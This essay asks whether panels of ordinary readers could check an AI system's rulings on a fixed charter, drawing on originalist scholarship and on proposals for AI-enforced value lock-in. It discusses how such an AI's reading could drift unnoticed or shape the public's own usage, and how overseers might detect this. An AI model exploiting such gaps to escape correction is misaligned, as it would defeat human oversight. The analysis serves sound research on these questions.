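# Ordinary Readers as Judges of a Machine Interpreter's Fidelity to a Constitution

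## What a lay panel reviewing a machine interpreter would be asked to judge

In many countries, judges settle disputes about a constitution's wording, and legal scholars have argued for decades about how they should interpret it. Originalists hold that a constitution means what it meant when people adopted it, and that officials today should keep to that meaning. Most commonly, they mean the original public meaning, which is what the text conveyed to the public at its adoption, whatever its drafters privately intended.

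Suppose an AI system interprets a fixed founding text, or charter, and keeps issuing rulings on what the charter requires, perhaps for centuries. A panel of people without legal training reviews each ruling and decides whether it is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the charter meant at adoption. The argument for giving ordinary people this job is that if a constitution means what its ordinary readers understood by it, ordinary readers ought to be able to recognise a faithful ruling. But the panel members are present-day readers, and they may only be reporting whether they find the ruling acceptable.

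In an invented case, a charter says that "no person shall be confined without a hearing". Eighty years after its adoption, the government detains a man, and an AI system takes his statement, questions him and orders his confinement, with no human involved. The man objects that he has had no hearing. The machine interpreter, a separate system, rules that a hearing before another machine is enough. Officials ask a lay panel whether that ruling is faithful to the charter, and the panel says yes.

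### Machines as guardians of a fixed text

Developers already train some AI systems to follow written charters. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue for a more ambitious idea, that AI could uphold a fixed set of commitments across a whole society almost indefinitely. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, an institution could preserve a detailed specification of its values without losing information, and pursue those values for millions of years. They claim that this is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone will do it. They are also more confident that the information would survive than that the AI systems' goals would never shift.

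Finnveden and colleagues consider writing a poor way to store values. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas raised by new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing an institution's goal as a mind instead. An AI system would talk with the institution's founders about how to read the goal in a wide range of edge cases, and the institution would then keep that system unchanged. Whenever an unclear situation came up, the institution would start a fresh copy, tell it the facts it needed, and ask for a judgment. The copy would have had no experiences since the founding that could have changed its values.

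The briefing is the weak point, because if the world has changed a lot, the copy has a lot to learn before it can judge anything. Finnveden and colleagues ask how anyone could then tell drift from a proper response to new information. They suggest three warning signs. The informed copy may plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly. A less informed copy may hear an accurate summary of the conclusion and be confident that the conclusion breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or copies may reach different answers because they heard the same arguments in a different order. So the institution should brief several copies in different ways, let them argue, and have less informed copies supervise the more informed ones.

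William MacAskill applies the scheme to constitutions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, stores copies of it in several places, and reloads the original to check that its working successors still follow the text. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them about the US Constitution directly, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

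All these checks compare the machine with an earlier state of itself or with its own copies. They would catch a departure from the interpreter's original reading of "hearing". If that reading was wrong, every fresh copy would repeat the mistake, and the copies would agree with one another. A lay panel is attractive partly because its judgment does not come from the machine.

### What originalists take to be fixed

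Many originalists think that asking Madison's ghost what he had intended would be asking the wrong question. Early originalists did care about the framers' intentions, but *The Fixation Thesis* (Solum, 2015) recounts that critics pointed out how hard it was to find a single intention among the members of a drafting convention and a ratifying convention in each state. In 1986 Antonin Scalia, who joined the Supreme Court that year, urged originalists to speak of original meaning instead.

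Solum describes originalism as a family of theories with two shared commitments. One is fixation: framing and ratification fix what a provision communicates. The other is the constraint principle, on which that fixed meaning ought to constrain what judges and other officials do. Fixation is a claim of fact about language, and Solum thinks it holds for any communication. In Middle English "deer" meant an animal of any kind. Someone who reads a twelfth-century letter about deer and thinks only of the animals that now go by that name has made a factual mistake, which later usage cannot turn into a correct reading. Solum calls the change in the word linguistic drift. Originalists differ over whether drafting or ratification is the moment of fixation, though it seldom matters, since a few years at most usually separate the two. (The Twenty-Seventh Amendment went to the states in 1789 and achieved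 ratification in 1992.)

Constraint is a claim about what officials ought to do, so it needs a different sort of defence, and many constitutional lawyers reject it. David Strauss (2003), in *Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle*, argues that interpretation should not aim at fidelity to the people who adopted the Constitution. He thinks people follow the text because it gives those who disagree a settled point they can all live with, and that interpreters should keep it fit for that use. If Strauss is right, a panel's report that people can live with a reading might by itself count in favour of that reading. For an originalist, the report would matter only if it also carried information about the fixed meaning.

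Lawyers use "meaning" for several things, which makes it easy to overstate what fixation covers. In *The Public Meaning Thesis*, Solum (2021) separates a provision's purpose, its application to particular cases, and its communicative content, which consists of the concepts and propositions the text conveys. Only the communicative content is fixed in the sense that matters here. The Americans who adopted the First Amendment in 1791 did not settle whether freedom of the press covers the internet. The amendment's content has not changed since then, but there are new facts to apply it to. Similarly, the public that adopted the hearing clause may never have imagined a machine that could question a detainee, but that alone does not make the ruling unfaithful. The ruling is faithful if the concept that "hearing" conveyed at adoption, together with the facts about this machine, covers what happened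 to the man.

Communicative content is also distinct from legal content, which is whatever content courts and other authorities assign to the text. For example, a court may give a statute a strained reading to save it from being unconstitutional, and that reading then has legal force even though the words would not ordinarily convey it. Solum calls finding communicative content "interpretation" and giving a text legal effect "construction." An interpretation is true or false, even if the evidence for it has been lost, whereas a construction needs normative reasons. Even in the easiest case, an official who reads the word "two" learns how many senators each state has but still needs a further reason to obey the text.

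"Hearing" is a vague word, and its communicative content may not settle every borderline case, such as, perhaps, an exchange of written messages or ninety seconds at a screen. Some originalists accept that officials must then build doctrine on other grounds. Others want a default rule, such as deference to elected officials, or think that the founders' own legal methods would settle these cases. Richard Fallon is more sceptical. In *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, he accepts that texts have minimal meanings that nobody disputes, but denies that there is a uniquely correct richer meaning where the founding generation itself disagreed. On his view, the hearing clause may have fixed only that some hearing must take place. If the founders' contemporaries disagreed about whether a human had to conduct it, the machine's ruling on that point is a construction, and a panel has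 no historical fact to check it against.

Originalists also disagree about whose understanding counts. Solum defines the public as the competent speakers of the language, at the time, in the place where the text has legal effect. He requires that the content was accessible to citizens, not that every citizen grasped every clause. Other originalists have a more expert reader in mind. *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024) distinguishes two audiences for the US Constitution. The lay public needed only a general understanding to elect the representatives who would ratify it, while officials needed the precision of legal language to carry it out. If "hearing" was a lawyers' term in the charter, with a settled list of requirements, a panel of laypeople is the wrong kind of reader, and would have been even in the year of adoption.

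### Three things a "yes" could register

The panel agreed that a hearing before a machine satisfies the clause. The panellists may have been judging the clause's original public meaning. If so, they were making a historical claim, for instance that people at the time understood a hearing as an occasion on which a person answers the case against him before somebody, or something, with the power to decide it. That claim may be false. Perhaps everyone eighty years ago assumed that a hearing is something one person gives another, and that assumption was part of what the clause conveyed. In that case the ruling is unfaithful, however many panellists endorse it.

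The answer may instead depend on present public meaning, which is what the same words convey to ordinary readers now. Suppose automated tribunals come to handle nearly every dispute over rent, fines and benefits, and people leave them saying they have had their hearing. A panellist who consults her own sense of the word "hearing" will agree that they had one, and she will be right about current usage.

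Eugene Volokh's *Interpreting the Constitution According to "Its Plain, Present, Public Meaning"* discusses a proposal by his fellow law professor Tom Bell to interpret the Constitution by what its words plainly mean to the public today. Bell complains that originalism and reliance on precedent both leave the Constitution readable only by specialists, and he argues that ratification does not bind later generations to an original meaning. A lay panel would be close to an ideal judge of present public meaning, but it would not be judging fidelity. Volokh doubts that Bell's test would often give an answer. He suspects that few Americans have any settled idea of what "an establishment of religion" is, apart from what they have picked up about its history or the courts' decisions.

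The remaining possibility is that panellists judge whether the ruling is acceptable. They may say yes because they think machine hearings are quick and even-handed, or that this particular man is dangerous, without having any view about what the word means. The nearest idea in legal theory is sociological legitimacy, which Fallon (2005), in *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, separates from legal and moral legitimacy. Gillian Metzger (2020), in *Considering Legitimacy*, describes it as public acceptance of the Supreme Court's authority. That is not quite the same as liking a decision, since people can accept a court's authority while deploring one of its rulings. Neither settles whether a ruling has the text right, because both are facts about current attitudes.

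A word's present meaning is hard to separate from what people find acceptable when the word is itself evaluative. Bell's main example is public flogging. He writes that people today would almost certainly call it cruel and unusual, while Scalia regarded it as stupid but not unconstitutional. Yet the meaning of "cruel" may not have changed; people may just have a different view of which punishments are cruel. A modern panel that called flogging cruel would be using the word in its ordinary sense and also expressing disapproval. "Hearing" is a less evaluative word, but it raises the same problem for anyone who thinks a hearing must by definition be fair.

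A "no" would need to be interpreted as carefully as a "yes". A panellist might accept the interpreter's whole account of what "hearing" means and still reject the ruling because she does not believe the machine took in anything the man told it. If she is asked only whether the ruling is faithful, her answer will not show that she objects to how the meaning was applied.

### Why the difference is invisible at first

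In the charter's first year, its original and present meanings would coincide. Solum gives the example of a California statute enacted in 2022, whose public meaning is what it communicates to competent English speakers in California at that time. In 2022, the original public and the present public are the same people. A panel drawn from them could rely on its own sense of the words, because that public's usage fixes the meaning. It would also know without research what had prompted the clause and what everyone took for granted. The panellists would only have to keep their liking for the result out of the verdict.

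Eighty years after the clause was adopted, the panel has no one who was an adult at the time. The context of its adoption has faded, and the meaning of "hearing" may have widened or narrowed. If it has widened to include automated sessions, the panel may approve a ruling that the original meaning forbids. If people surrounded by automated review have come to reserve the word for the rare occasions when a human judge listens, the panel would reject a ruling that was faithful to the original meaning. The panel can't detect either change from the clause itself, because its eight words are the same.

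The interpreter may have helped to change what a word means to the panel. The US Constitution protects people from being "twice put in jeopardy of life or limb", and Volokh observes that on a plain modern reading this would cover only defendants who face death or dismemberment. Laypeople who read it more broadly do so because they know something about current law. Under a machine interpreter, current law is largely the machine's own past rulings. Panellists who grew up with those rulings have learned partly from them what counts as a hearing. If the machine made an early mistake about the word and repeated it for long enough, the mistake could become the word's ordinary meaning. A panel that approved it would then be accurately reporting how its members use the word.

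## The argument that a constitution means what its ordinary readers understood

A panel whose members learned the charter's words partly from the machine is a questionable source on what those words meant eighty years earlier. The argument for consulting it anyway starts from the claim that the drafters wrote for ordinary people, so ordinary people's understanding counts. Lawrence Solum has defended that claim in detail for the US Constitution.

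Solum (2020), in *Themes from Fallon on Constitutional Theory*, divides the argument into a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that the drafters wrote for the public, mostly in ordinary English. The normative claim is that the public's understanding should bind officials where it differed from what the drafters privately meant. Most of the argument supports the descriptive claim, which rests on a general account of how people communicate.

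### Whom the drafters were writing for

Solum takes that account from the philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose a driver stops at a junction at night and another car flashes its lights at him. He reasons that the other driver must want him to think his own lights are off and has no reason to deceive him, so his lights must be off. She gets her message across because he recognises what she intends him to believe. On Grice's view, a speaker means what she intends her audience to grasp by recognising that intention, so she has to consider what that audience can recognise. Someone writing to a colleague can leave a lot out, but she has to spell out more if she expects the letter to end up in an archive and wants historians to follow it.

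The drafters of the US Constitution could not assume that their readers would know them. The convention met in secret, and James Madison's notes did not appear in print for decades. Few readers knew who had written which clause. Readers lived from what is now Maine to Georgia, and the drafters knew that later generations would read the text knowing even less about how it was written.

Solum considers four readerships the drafters might have had in mind: the members of the Philadelphia Convention, the delegates to the state ratifying conventions, the lawyers and judges who would apply the text, and members of the public who could read English or follow it when it was read aloud. The convention was proposing a text for other people to ratify and carry out, so it cannot have been writing only for itself. The ratifying delegates cannot have been the whole audience either, because voters had to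 choose them and new officials had to work from the document afterwards. The only serious alternative to the public is therefore the lawyers and judges. The text contains phrases such as "Bill of Attainder", but writers often use technical phrases in work meant for general readers, and many of the people who had to use this document were not lawyers. George Washington and Benjamin Franklin had no legal training, and voters and jurors also had parts to play in the new government.

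The Constitution's opening words, "We the People of the United States", are evidence that it was addressed to the public. Printers had produced as many as two hundred separate printings by the end of 1787, and in Connecticut people debated the text in town meetings before choosing their delegates. Solum also relies on the political theory of the period. Americans who thought the people were sovereign concluded that the people must take part in ratifying a constitution, and they could hardly do so meaningfully if they could not find out what it meant.

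Judges have said much the same since. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, wrote in his 1833 treatise that "the people must be supposed to read" constitutions with the help of common sense. In *United States v. Sprague*, a 1931 Prohibition case, Justice Owen Roberts wrote that "the Constitution was written to be understood by the voters". Antonin Scalia repeated that line for the majority in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), which recognised an individual right to keep a gun at home. Advocates of lay review can quote these lines, but they are weak evidence about the drafters, since Story wrote 46 years after the convention and Roberts 144. Both judges were also describing how a voter would read the text, and neither proposed asking voters how they read it.

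Some of Solum's evidence is older. In January 1788 an opponent of ratification who wrote as "Brutus" predicted that federal courts would read the Constitution's words according to "their ordinary and popular use". In 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall explained that the document was so short because, with the detail of a legal code, it "would probably never be understood by the public".

If the drafters were writing for the public, they could rely only on the common senses of words and on widely known facts to supply what the words left out. The clause forbidding any bill of attainder or ex post facto law does not name a legislature, but readers could see from the clauses around it that it limited Congress. The drafters could not rely on what they had said to one another behind closed doors. Solum imagines that Gouverneur Morris, who did much of the final drafting, put a semicolon into Article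 IV to forbid dividing a state in two even with its consent, while the public took the clause to allow division with consent. Solum would follow the public's reading, because the public and its delegates debated and ratified that reading and could not have ratified an intention that Morris kept to himself.

### From the first readers to a present-day panel

Solum's argument stops in the years of adoption. He concludes that a provision means what it conveyed to the public then, and he looks for that meaning in historical evidence. Getting from there to a panel that reviews a machine's rulings takes several more premises. Originalists of Solum's kind defend these:

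- Adoption fixes what a provision conveys.
- The fixed meaning ought to constrain officials, and so would constrain a machine interpreter.
- What a provision conveys is what it conveyed, or made accessible, to the ordinary public of the time.

A supporter of lay review has to add these:

- Ordinary readers today understand the charter's words, and the circumstances behind them, much as its first readers did.
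- Panellists report what the clause conveys, and keep that apart from how it applies to the case and from whether they like the outcome.
- Pooling the panellists' separate answers yields the public meaning.

None of the additions follows from what originalists defend. The claim that meaning is fixed at adoption even counts against the idea that present readers resemble the first ones, because Solum insists on the date of adoption to keep out later changes in usage. His account does give lay review a little support. The framers could expect knowledge of the founding to fade, so they had a reason to rely less on context, as people do when they write for an archive. A charter written this way would lose less as the context disappeared, but it would not be protected if one of its words changed its meaning.

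It is difficult for a panel to separate what a constitution means from how it applies to a case, because officials show the panel a ruling, which combines the two. Solum treats even the framers' expectations about particular cases as non-binding evidence of meaning, so a panel's opinion about one detainee can hardly carry more weight.

Pooling raises the summing problem, which early originalists met when they looked for a single intention among a convention's members. Solum answers that nothing needs adding up, because the members can all share one simple intention while understanding particular clauses differently. A politician who delivers a speechwriter's text means to convey whatever the text conveys, even if he is thinking about something else. Delegates who vote for a draft likewise adopt the meaning it already has, even if they misread a clause. They intend to convey what the drafter's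 words convey to the public, which Solum calls a second-order intention.

On this account, the public meaning is not a total of individual readings, and a panel's votes could only measure whether a ruling is faithful, not make it so. Solum does use numbers when he asks whether a clause conveyed anything definite. He thinks agreement among something like 90% of the public would be enough, whereas a clause that 60% read one way and 40% read in a substantially different way would be irreducibly ambiguous. Officials would then have to settle it by construction.

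This is awkward for panels that decide by majority. Suppose that sixty out of a hundred panellists accept the machine's reading of "hearing", and that the panel as a whole reads the word exactly as the charter's first readers did. Under a majority rule, officials would certify the ruling as faithful. But by Solum's standard, the vote would show that the clause had no single public meaning on this point for the ruling to be faithful to. A panel would have to report the size of the split, and officials would need a way to answer that the text does not decide the question.

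### Legal language and the word "public"

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, two originalist law professors, think the theory's name has misled people. In *What Is Original Public Meaning* they trace the phrase to Scalia's turn from intention to meaning in 1986. Gary Lawson was probably the first academic to use the full phrase "original public meaning", in 1992. Scalia and Lawson were contrasting what a text expresses with what its authors may secretly have intended. A technical legal meaning is public in that sense, because it isn't secret. By their account, the first person to use the phrase unambiguously for lay people's understanding was Solum, in 2008.

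If the history is right, the phrase "public meaning" does not imply a role for ordinary readers. Solum's own argument is unaffected, because it depends on whom the drafters addressed and not on that phrase. McGinnis and Rappaport therefore attack his argument separately. They say we find out what language a document is in by examining the document. They count at least 100 terms with legal meanings in the Constitution, possibly as many as 250, and argue that its drafters framed some clauses with lawyers' rules of interpretation in mind. They also think ratification proves less than Solum believes, because the people chose delegates instead of approving the text directly, and one reason for using delegates is that they know things the public does not.

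Their example of what a lay reading can miss is the word "unusual" in the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Its meaning is unclear from an ordinary dictionary, but at common law, the body of law that English courts built up case by case, it meant contrary to long-settled practice. The difference could matter a good deal to a lay panel, because a punishment that a government invented three years ago and now imposes every week is usual in the everyday sense but unusual in the older legal one.

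McGinnis and Rappaport have since extended the argument in an article, abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *McGinnis & Rappaport on the Constitution's Own Interpretive Method* (2026). They argue that the legal meanings of words and the interpretive rules in force at adoption together settle many questions that other originalists leave to construction. They also report historical support for a "51–49 rule", under which an interpreter must choose the better-supported reading even when the evidence is closely divided. The rule concerns the weight of the evidence about a text, so a 51 to 49 vote on a lay panel would not satisfy it. The vote would be one piece of evidence, and probably a minor one if the text is in legal language.

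Solum accepts that the Constitution contains terms of art, but he thinks the public could still learn their meaning if readers could recognise a phrase as technical and find out what it meant with reasonable effort. A farmer in western Massachusetts who came across "Letters of Marque and Reprisal", which license private ships to seize enemy vessels, could have asked a lawyer or a sea captain. Solum borrows this idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who observed that people can use the word "gold" without knowing how to test for gold, because they rely on others who do.

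The hard cases are words with both an everyday and a legal sense, because a reader may see no reason to ask anyone what they mean. McGinnis and Rappaport give the example of "recess". The Constitution lets the president fill vacancies during "the Recess of the Senate", and in everyday use a lunch break is also a recess. Solum replies that the same clause mentions the Senate's "Session", from which an attentive reader can gather that the recess is the gap between sessions. McGinnis and Rappaport overstate his position when they describe him as refusing ever to give such words a legal meaning. He accepts the legal sense where context available to the public makes it clear, while McGinnis and Rappaport would also consult the word's history in legal sources, which most of the public could not do.

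Both sides can cite people at the founding who read the text their way. At Virginia's ratifying convention, George Mason argued that the ban on ex post facto laws would stop Congress from paying war debts at less than face value. Edmund Randolph had said that the phrase covered only criminal matters, and Mason answered that lawyers might use it that way, but that in common use it meant any retrospective law. Solum takes the speech as strong evidence that people expected ordinary meanings to prevail, though he does not call it decisive. Mason opposed ratification, so he had a reason to make the clause seem alarmingly broad. Ten years later, in *Calder v. Bull*, the Supreme Court confined the clause to criminal laws, as Randolph had.

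New Jersey courts faced a similar question about the word "jury". The state's 1776 constitution guaranteed trial by jury without giving a number, and a statute provided for juries of six. In *Holmes v. Walton* the judges held that six was not enough. McGinnis and Rappaport argue that the judges were applying a legal meaning, since the everyday word would have allowed six. Solum points out that the guarantee "confirmed" a right already in the law, so any reader could see that existing law supplied the details, and he thinks most people probably knew that a jury had twelve members. This seems right about New Jersey in 1776, but it depends on what people then happened to know, and a panel drawn from a country without jury trials would not know how many members a jury had.

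For the charter, the dispute depends on whether "hearing" was a legal term and whether anyone could tell. If the drafters meant a settled list of requirements but gave no sign of it, McGinnis and Rappaport would enforce the list provided the legal context supported it, while Solum would enforce the everyday meaning. If the drafters did give a sign, Solum would have panellists ask a lawyer what the word required, as ordinary readers may well expect to do with legal terms. But the panel's verdict would then depend on its adviser, and if that adviser were the machine interpreter, the panel would not be a check on it.

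### A reader whom lawyers construct

A charter could avoid technical vocabulary and still give a panel of ordinary readers no authority over its meaning. Researchers have begun surveying the public to test whether textualist judges, who decide by a statute's words, correctly identified the "ordinary meaning" of particular laws. They assume that ordinary meaning is a fact about how people understand language. In *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"*, Grove (2022) replies that lawyers can treat it as a legal concept instead, and that many prominent textualists have long done so.

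The concept of ordinary meaning is used partly to distinguish a word's everyday sense from a trade or scientific one. In 1853 the Supreme Court had to decide whether imported shawls were "wearing apparel", which carried a higher tariff. Some evidence suggested that merchants did not use the phrase for shawls, but the Court preferred the everyday sense, which plainly included them. To find an ordinary meaning, textualists ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand the words. They disagree about how well informed this reader is, and Grove thinks that choice needs legal and normative reasons. Researchers cannot make it by running a survey. When the public and a judge disagree, the people surveyed may not have known what the judge's reader is presumed to know.

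Some originalists hold the same view of constitutions. Lawson and Guy Seidman, whom Fallon quotes in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, say that the test is the hypothetical understanding of "a reasonable person who is artificially constructed by lawyers", not what any actual people thought. Lawson and Patricia Granger, whose work McGinnis and Rappaport discuss, would count a right as recognised by the founding public if people would have acknowledged it after hearing all the relevant arguments and information. On their view, electronic surveillance can be a "search" under the Fourth Amendment because the eighteenth-century public would have classed it as one if told about the technology, even though no poll in 1791 could have confirmed this, since nobody had the information.

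If fidelity means agreement with a constructed reasonable reader, a lay verdict cannot be the test of it, but it might still be evidence. Courts also use a reasonable person to judge negligence, and they still hear evidence of what people in a trade normally do. The constructed reader is supposed to be a competent speaker of the language, so what competent speakers say about an everyday word has some bearing on how that reader would understand it. Solum's view is more favorable to a lay panel, because he treats the reasonable reader as only a heuristic and holds that the text conveyed its content to real people.

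Fallon observes that originalists use both definitions, what a reasonable person would have understood and what the actual public did understand, and that the choice usually makes little practical difference because nobody can now discover what most people in the past understood. It would matter for a lay panel. If the standard is a reasonable person's understanding, officials might reasonably brief the panellists until they knew as much as that hypothetical reader, much as Lawson and Granger imagine informing the founders' public. If the standard is the actual public's understanding, the same briefing could spoil the evidence by giving panellists information that the first readers never had.

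Another problem is that a machine interpreter would presumably construct the imagined reader itself. It could give that reader exactly the knowledge that leads to the ruling it has already reached, and nobody could refute it by pointing out that real people read the clause differently. Fallon makes a related complaint about human originalists, that a "reasonable person" standard guides nobody until its users say what this person looks for and how to tell when he has got it right. If this objection succeeds, it removes some of the panel's authority, but it also makes some outside check on the interpreter more desirable. A charter could partly address this problem by specifying in advance what its reasonable reader knows.

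### Where the first readers disagreed

Solum and his originalist critics all assume that there was some understanding of the text at adoption, which a later reader could get right or wrong. Fallon doubts that there was one for most of the questions that reach a court. If a friend suggests meeting at the usual spot, the listener knows where to go because he knows the friend. Constitutional provisions typically have several authors, sometimes unknown, who may have meant different things. Fallon argues that because the public lacked a friend's knowledge of the speaker, it could take little from the text beyond its minimal meaning.

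Fallon's main example is the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects the "privileges or immunities" of citizens and "the equal protection of the laws". Drawing on the historian Eric Foner, he argues that ideas of equality were in flux when Congress proposed the amendment in 1866, just after the Civil War. The shared understanding of these clauses could not settle whether a state might enforce segregation in social life, discriminate in public education, or keep women from practising law. Historians can find out who held which view, but Fallon argues that their research cannot make any one of those views the public meaning.

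Solum replies that strangers routinely communicate more than the literal meaning of their words. Passers-by who see a "No Trespassing" sign on a fence around a field do not know who wrote it or put it up. Its literal meaning could be that no trespassing has occurred, but they understand that it forbids them to enter that field. Solum also thinks Fallon asks too much by requiring nearly all competent and informed residents to agree, when broad agreement should be enough. And he separates disagreement among the first readers from disagreement among scholars today about what those readers understood. A clause may be ambiguous if its first readers disagreed about it, but when scholars disagree about the past, one side may have better evidence.

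Solum also contests Fallon's examples. In *Bradwell v. Illinois* (1873), the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to refuse Myra Bradwell admission to the bar, although she had passed its examination. Following M. Frances Rooney, Solum argues that the Fourteenth Amendment's original meaning supported Bradwell, because women were citizens and the privileges of citizens included the right to pursue a lawful occupation. States defended the exclusion by claiming that women lacked the mental capacity for legal work, but he regards this as a false factual belief, not part of what the amendment's words conveyed. Fallon answers that another section, which ties a state's seats in Congress to voting rights, protects only "male" citizens, and that some people took this as a sign that the amendment tolerated some unequal treatment of the sexes. Solum responds that voting was a political right, whereas practising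 a profession was a civil one.

Solum favours Christopher Green's view that the Equal Protection Clause chiefly promised people the state's protection against violence, theft and fraud. He concedes that this reading probably still leaves some questions open, and that these two clauses may be the best examples Fallon could have picked.

The fence sign shows that readers can fill out a text without knowing its author. But they rely mostly on the sign's setting, and it has only one sensible meaning. It does not follow that readers in the 1860s all filled out "privileges or immunities" in the same way. Solum agrees that only research on each clause could establish that they did, which he describes as a project for a generation of scholars.

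A lay panel cannot replace the research. If a panel today were asked whether a state that bars women from practising law violates their privileges as citizens, nearly everyone would presumably say yes. According to Rooney and Solum, that is also the original meaning. But the panel would give the same answer if Fallon were right that the amendment's first readers were divided, so its answer would not help decide between the two views.

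### Clauses on which lay evidence could bear

The US Constitution gives each state two senators, and all of these writers would expect ordinary readers to understand that correctly. If a machine interpreter ruled that a state could have three, a panel of ordinary readers could reliably reject the ruling. For clauses this clear, a panel is an inexpensive safeguard against an interpreter that has broken down or been tampered with, though people would probably notice such an obvious error without one.

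A panel can contribute little on obviously technical phrases. Panellists could confirm that "Letters of Marque and Reprisal" sounds like legal language, but Solum would send them to an expert or a reference book for its meaning, and McGinnis and Rappaport would go to the legal sources themselves.

Asking ordinary readers is most promising for everyday words with no competing legal sense, such as "wearing apparel". McGinnis and Rappaport accept that the language of the law includes all of ordinary English, so the everyday sense often governs on their view as well. Competent speakers are a good source for that sense, as long as it hasn't changed. Someone who prefers a constructed reader can also use their answers, after adjusting for anything that reader knows and the speakers don't.

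McGinnis and Rappaport disagree with Solum about words that have both an ordinary and a legal sense. For McGinnis and Rappaport, someone with legal training must first decide whether the legal sense applies, and lay understanding matters only if it does not. On Solum's view, a lay panel could help with that decision, because it depends on whether an ordinary reader would notice that the word was technical. Lawyers are badly placed to judge this. Grove recalls her mother asking whether her next article would be about sitting, after Grove mentioned writing one about "standing", the lawyers' term for a party's right to bring a case.

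Fallon would accept evidence from ordinary readers only about the undisputed core of a broad phrase like "equal protection of the laws". Solum could accept it about more of the phrase's meaning where the first readers broadly agreed, but a modern panel cannot know whether they did.

The charter's "hearing" could be an everyday word, a double one or a broad one. Suppose the machine had ruled that pinning a notice to the man's cell door counts as a hearing. Unless the drafters had used the word in some peculiar legal sense, a panel's rejection of that ruling would carry weight under each of these theories, because even the minimal meaning requires giving a person a chance to speak. The ruling that another machine may conduct the hearing is harder to classify. Perhaps lawyers at the time had a settled requirement about who must preside, or perhaps the public was divided or had never formed a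 view. If the everyday sense governs and the first readers broadly shared it, the panel can report that sense, provided that "hearing" still means what it meant when the charter was new.

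## Historical records of who read the text and how its words have changed

The charter is invented, so it has no history that could show whether "hearing" still means what it meant when the charter was new. Such changes can be studied in the US Constitution, because its first readers left letters, pamphlets and books, and people have kept using its words for more than two centuries. These records bear on lay review's assumptions that ordinary readers had a common understanding of the text when it was adopted, and that its words still convey that understanding to later readers.

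### The first readers

Printers and town meetings brought the Constitution to a wide public within months, but some of those people did not read English. In *Founding-Era Translations of the U.S. Constitution*, Mulligan, Douma and colleagues study the German and Dutch versions made for readers in Pennsylvania and New York. A translator has to choose a meaning for every phrase, so each version shows how one person of the time understood the whole document, including the clauses that nobody argued about.

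Written Description's *Founding Era Translations of Progress* (2014), a blog post about this research, gives the patent and copyright clause in English and German. The English empowers Congress "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and the German translates "Progress" as "Aufnahme". German speakers today mostly use that word for a reception, an admission or a recording, so many of them would need help with the translation. A Pennsylvanian who read only German in 1787 depended on the translator's judgment. If the translator misjudged a phrase, that reader and an English-speaking neighbour could both have read the Constitution carefully and understood it differently. In *Originalist Methodology*, Solum (2017) acknowledges that people who spoke no English could not access the text's meaning, but still counts that meaning as public.

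Others could not read the text in any language. Lee and Phillips (2019), in *Data-Driven Originalism*, cite an estimate that about 90% of white men in New England could read in the years around ratification, against about 48% of white women. The estimate leaves out everyone who was not white and anyone outside New England. People who couldn't read might still hear the text read aloud, but almost no women could vote for the delegates who would decide whether to ratify it, and enslaved people had no say.

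These exclusions might affect how much weight a later judge should give the first readers' understanding. Dorf, in *A Comment on Text, Time and Audience Understanding in Constitutional Law* (1995), imagines a federal law that bars women from appearing as attorneys. The men who ratified the Fifth Amendment in 1791 would not have thought its guarantee of "due process of law" forbade such a law. Dorf argues that they would have read the clause this way because they lived in a society that denied women the vote, and that their understanding may therefore count against reading it their way. Solum would reply that the ratifiers' expectations about particular laws were never part of what the clause conveyed. But Dorf's warning also applies to a modern panel, because he cautions judges against deferring to any group of readers, past or present, without asking why they understand the text as they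 do.

Even the people who could read and vote are hard to reduce to one reader. In *Joe the Ploughman Reads the Constitution*, the historian Jack Rakove (2011) makes fun of the attempt by inventing a farmer and imagining which books he owned. Joe probably had a Bible and some almanacs, which would not have helped him much in interpreting the Constitution. The more serious problem is that originalists want a reader who has not taken sides. A citizen who cared enough to study the Constitution in 1787 would probably have joined the argument about it, and someone who had ignored the argument was likely to be among the least informed. Rakove concludes that the disinterested reader exists only in the minds of modern jurists.

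Rakove also argues that Americans were still working out what some of the Constitution's main words meant, including "constitution" itself. In 1766 John Adams had no document to point to when he wrote about the constitution of the British empire, so he compared it to a human body and to a clock. Ten years later an anonymous pamphleteer complained that writers had used the word "without any determinate sense". Americans then redefined it by writing constitutions of their own. Rakove thinks "executive power" had a similarly unsettled history. So a reader in 1787 could be unsure what such a term covered without having misunderstood it.

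Readers also had no universally agreed maxims for interpreting the Constitution, according to *Reading the Constitution, 1787–91* (Cornell, 2019), which describes a divided and contentious public. This division is a difficulty for Solum's use of Grice, who assumed that speakers and listeners cooperate, because people campaigning for or against ratification often had reasons to mislead. James Madison held in 1791 that the meaning the ratifying conventions had given the text should prevail. Cornell calls this theory novel, since lawyers traditionally read statutes by looking for the lawmakers' intentions.

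This evidence suggests that "the ordinary reader" is shorthand for a range of readings, which is narrow for the number of senators and wide for "executive power". It does not show that the first readers disagreed about what every clause meant, since people can quarrel over whether to adopt a rule because they agree on what it says. A modern panel could not reproduce that range by copying the founding electorate. It would have to exclude women, which would be unacceptable, and the remaining men would still speak modern English.

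### Drift that readers notice and drift that they miss

Article IV of the Constitution requires the United States to protect each state "against Invasion" and, if the state asks, "against domestic Violence". In the eighteenth century, "domestic violence" meant riot or rebellion inside a state, but most people now use it for assaults within a household.

Lee and Phillips searched two large collections of American texts for the phrase "domestic violence", and two people separately classified each use after reading at least a paragraph on either side of it. Of 77 uses between 1760 and 1979, about 98% referred to insurrection and none clearly to abuse in the home. Of 194 uses between 1980 and 2009, about 96% referred to abuse in the home and only one to insurrection. Before 1980 the phrase often appeared near "invasion" and "suppress", and afterwards near "women" and "victims".

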